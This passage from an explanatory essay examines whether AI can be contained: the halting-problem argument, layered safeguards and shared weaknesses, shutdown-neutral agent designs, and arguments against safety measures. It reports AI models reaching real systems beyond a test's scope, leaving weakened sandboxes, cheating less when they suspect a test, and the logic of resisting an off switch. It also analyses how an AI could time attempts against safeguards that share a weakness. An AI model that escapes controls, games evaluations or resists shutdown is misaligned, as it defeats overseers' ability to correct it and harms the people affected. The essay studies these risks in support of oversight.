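The first step of `halt_then_harm` only computes, so it can't hurt anyone, and the program is harmful exactly when that step finishes and the harmful second step runs. A guard that could always determine whether `halt_then_harm` is harmful could also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Since a superintelligence could presumably run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

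The theorem is correct, but it applies to a guard that must judge every possible program correctly. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is itself pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. People can often establish what a particular program does. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, there were about 40 tiny programs with five internal states that no one had been able to prove run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which five-state programs run forever, using a computer-checked proof, though no method can do this for programs of every size.

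A guard can also be useful without being exact. The theorem doesn't rule out a guard that blocks everything it can't prove harmless, including some good programs, or one that has a small chance of letting a harmful program through. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal computer. By their reasoning, no procedure could predict what every possible prisoner with those tools will do. Prisons still hold most of their inmates, because a locked door works even if nobody can predict what the prisoner will think.

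Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people safely run billions of programs without a formal guarantee, but doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. They add that engineers can prove only highly restricted programs safe, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. This difficulty is serious but has little to do with the halting problem. Even if every program were certain to stop, a guard would still have to predict how the world would respond to the AI's actions.

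The same theorem applies to the AI. It can't have a procedure that decides, for every possible safeguard, whether that safeguard would ever catch it. It would have to judge the particular safeguards around it, and it could judge them wrongly.

### Several imperfect safeguards

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of an AI's attempts to do something forbidden. If they fail independently, all three miss only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of attempts. But if 5% of attempts hit a weakness that all three share, at least 5% get through, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness won't lower that 5%. Majority voting has the same limit. Halving the share of attempts that hit the weakness would help more than adding any number of safeguards that also have it.

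Shared weaknesses are hard to avoid. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne point out in *AI Safety* (2024) that safeguards depend on the people who program them, the regulators who set the rules and the devices that cut the power. Three monitoring programs that alert the same engineer will all fail if that engineer is asleep.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests, so the misconfiguration removed a second barrier.

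The search for these incidents was fallible too. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The figure of 0.1% also depends on the AI being unable to tell which attempts will get through. An infallible AI would wait for the one attempt in a thousand that all three safeguards miss, so any gap would be enough. Suppose instead that a fallible AI considers many possible attempts and recognises 90% of those that would work, but also approves some that would fail. The table gives the chance that the first attempt it approves gets through.

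| Failing attempts that the AI wrongly approves | Safeguards fail separately | Safeguards share a 5% weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (it can't tell the difference) | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% | 83% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

An AI that wrongly approves only one in a hundred of the attempts that would fail is a very good judge. If its safeguards had no weakness in common, it would still get caught more than nine times in ten, because attempts that would fail far outnumber those that would succeed. A weakness shared by the safeguards removes most of that protection.

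An AI's mistakes protect people only if people act on the ones they catch. Suppose the AI has a 0.1% chance of escaping on each attempt. If people let it keep trying, it has a 63% chance of escaping at least once in a thousand attempts. If they stop it for good the first time they catch it, its chance of ever escaping stays at about 0.1%.

### Accidents and actions that can't be undone

An AI can need containing even if it doesn't want to escape, because it can damage a real company without meaning to if it believes that it is attacking a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected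 real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, a precaution that works whatever the model's reasons were.

Limits on irreversible actions have the same advantage. A company can keep recoverable copies of the files an agent deletes for a month, or delay the agent's large payments by a day. The AI in the previous section, which runs laboratories and power grids, has a 10% annual chance of causing a catastrophe. If such limits let people reverse 99% of its dangerous mistakes in time, that chance falls to about 0.1%, even though the AI errs as often as before. An off switch alone wouldn't achieve this, because people might use it only after the damage is done.

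Delays also slow down useful work, and a published secret or a released microbe can't be recalled, however long the waiting period. Someone has to check actions like these before the AI takes them, and that check can also fail.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

People can't rely on an off switch if the AI resists it. In the off-switch game, an AI accepts shutdown when it expects human judgement to improve the decision, so an AI that is overconfident in its own judgement may refuse. Elliott Thornley, who defended preferential gaps against the money-pump arguments, proposes using them to design an AI that has no preference about whether it is shut down.

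The main condition is called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, and the agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both last equally long. For example, an agent that collects coins may prefer three coins to two if it is shut down after an hour either way. But it has no preference between being shut down after one hour with three coins and after two hours with ten.

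This has to be a gap in the agent's preferences rather than indifference. If the agent were exactly indifferent between the two-hour trajectory and each of the one-hour trajectories, it would also have to be indifferent between three coins and two, and would then have no reason to do its job. The proposal therefore requires the agent to have incomplete preferences.

Thornley adds a condition for gambles, called timestep dominance. The agent won't choose an option that is worse for some shutdown times and better for none. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will press the off switch after an hour, and the agent can spend one coin to block the switch:

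| | Coins if it stops after one hour | Coins if it stops after two hours | Chance of a second hour | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 10 | 50% | 6.5 |
| Block the switch | 2 | 9 | 100% | 9 |

An agent that maximises its average number of coins blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares 3 coins with 2 and 10 coins with 9, so it leaves the switch alone. It doesn't need to trust human judgement or be uncertain about its goal to do this.

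In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. They reduced the reward for trajectory lengths that an agent kept choosing, so that it learned to vary them. They scored the agents on usefulness and on neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

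The usefulness score compares an agent only with what it could have achieved in a trajectory of the same length, so an agent can score perfectly and still achieve less than it could have. In the coin example without an off switch, an agent that chose each length half the time and collected every coin available would score perfectly but average 6.5 coins, while one that always stayed for two hours would collect 10. A company might not accept that loss. It might also keep training the agent on long jobs until the agent came to prefer long trajectories.

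The argument that the agent won't block the switch also assumes that blocking leaves it worse off. If blocking had no downside, the agent would have no preference either way and might do it by chance. If blocking brought a side benefit, such as computing power that the monitoring software had been using, the agent could do better in trajectories of both lengths. Designers would have to make sure that interference always leaves the agent worse off. They would also have to define shutdown carefully, since an agent that stops on command might leave a copy running.

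Imperfect training is a further problem. Suppose an agent mostly follows Thornley's rule but gives some weight $w$ to the average number of coins. Blocking the switch costs it one coin at either length and raises the average by 2.5, so it blocks the switch when

$$2.5\,w > 1 - w,$$

or when $w$ is above about 29%. That leaves a lot of room for error. But if the second hour could bring 1,000 coins instead of 10, a weight of just 0.2% would be enough. So a flaw too small to notice in a gridworld could matter when the agent has much more to gain. And even an agent that meets the conditions exactly might unplug the switch by accident because it doesn't know what the cable is for.

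### What a low escape rate means

Evidence about whether current models respect their limits comes mostly from tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one test of Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and counted the scenarios in which a model used files or login details from outside it.

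| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The drop from 39% is large, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means little, since Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to distinguish such rates reliably. These rates also come from a sandbox with known weaknesses. If one real sandbox in a hundred had a similar weakness and models behaved as they did in the test, they would go outside the sandbox in about 0.03% of tasks, which is still about 310 incidents per million tasks.

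However, models may not behave as they did in the test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a separate audit, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), investigators looked for signs of this suspicion inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts, they connected the suspicion to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

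The effect could be modest or very large. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and never left the sandbox in those, its rate in the remaining scenarios would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. If it suspected a test in 95% of them, its rate in the rest could be as high as 62%.

A small experiment suggests that some models behave better when they know what a test is for. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, sometimes adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative.

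Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose improved its score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered its score. This fits peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that there was a test and what it was for.

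Researchers can measure such effects by giving a model the same task with and without the clues. Like the consistency checks on chess engines, this comparison reveals a problem even if no one knows how the model would behave in real use. But the researchers have to know which clues to change, and a capable model may detect others.

### Would failing early be better?

If safeguards are bound to fail eventually, it might be better for them to fail while AI is still weak. Cappelen and colleagues build an argument against AI safety measures on this idea. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her fall now and break a few bones.

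The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues use "failure" to mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to aircraft maintenance checklists or sterilising surgical instruments, because these precautions don't obviously make aircraft or scalpels more dangerous over time.

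The first premise would be reasonable if the risk never fell. A constant risk of 5% a year adds up to a 92% chance of failure within 50 years. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve so quickly. They argue that preventing harm takes ever greater precision, while causing it doesn't, and that the people and devices safeguards rely on will never be perfect. These problems make failure likely, but not certain, if AI keeps growing more powerful, and people could also stop making it more powerful.

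The second premise is doubtful when a safety measure also limits the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues concede that giving the climber handles could be a great idea, because she could grab them on the way down as well as on the way up. Backups and limits on irreversible actions work the same way. They reply that damage is often harder to undo than to prevent, and that even these measures can change when failures happen. Such a change can increase the expected damage even if the average date of failure stays the same. For example, if damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average.

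The third premise applies to measures that let developers proceed to more powerful systems. It doesn't apply to a measure that limits an AI's power, such as not letting it control a power grid. Such a measure is more like a rope that stops the climber from going above four feet.

The fourth premise is hard to reject, but it concerns everything that happens afterwards, while the third concerns only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you will still have saved 2,000 lives. They agree that you should save the village, but reply that with AI, unlike in this example, later disasters aren't certain, and an early one might make people more careful.

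The argument then depends on how much people would learn from the early disaster. Suppose it would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a billion. If a safety measure would prevent the early disaster without reducing the risk of the later one, letting the early disaster happen would save lives on average as long as it cut the chance of the later one by more than 1 in 100,000. But if the measure would reduce the later risk by more than the disaster would, the measure is better. The argument therefore works only if people learn more from a catastrophe than from developing and using safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues themselves doubt that people would learn enough from failures, because the lessons have to pass through the same fallible institutions. The limited response to the incidents of 2026 supports that doubt.

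People can also learn from failures that kill nobody. After Mythos 5's actions in the UK test, the institute changed how it runs such tests. Containment lets an AI make mistakes where they do little damage and people can study them. But some measures make an AI look safe without making it safer, such as retraining a model until it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. Its developers would then trust it with more power and no longer see the small failures that could have warned them.
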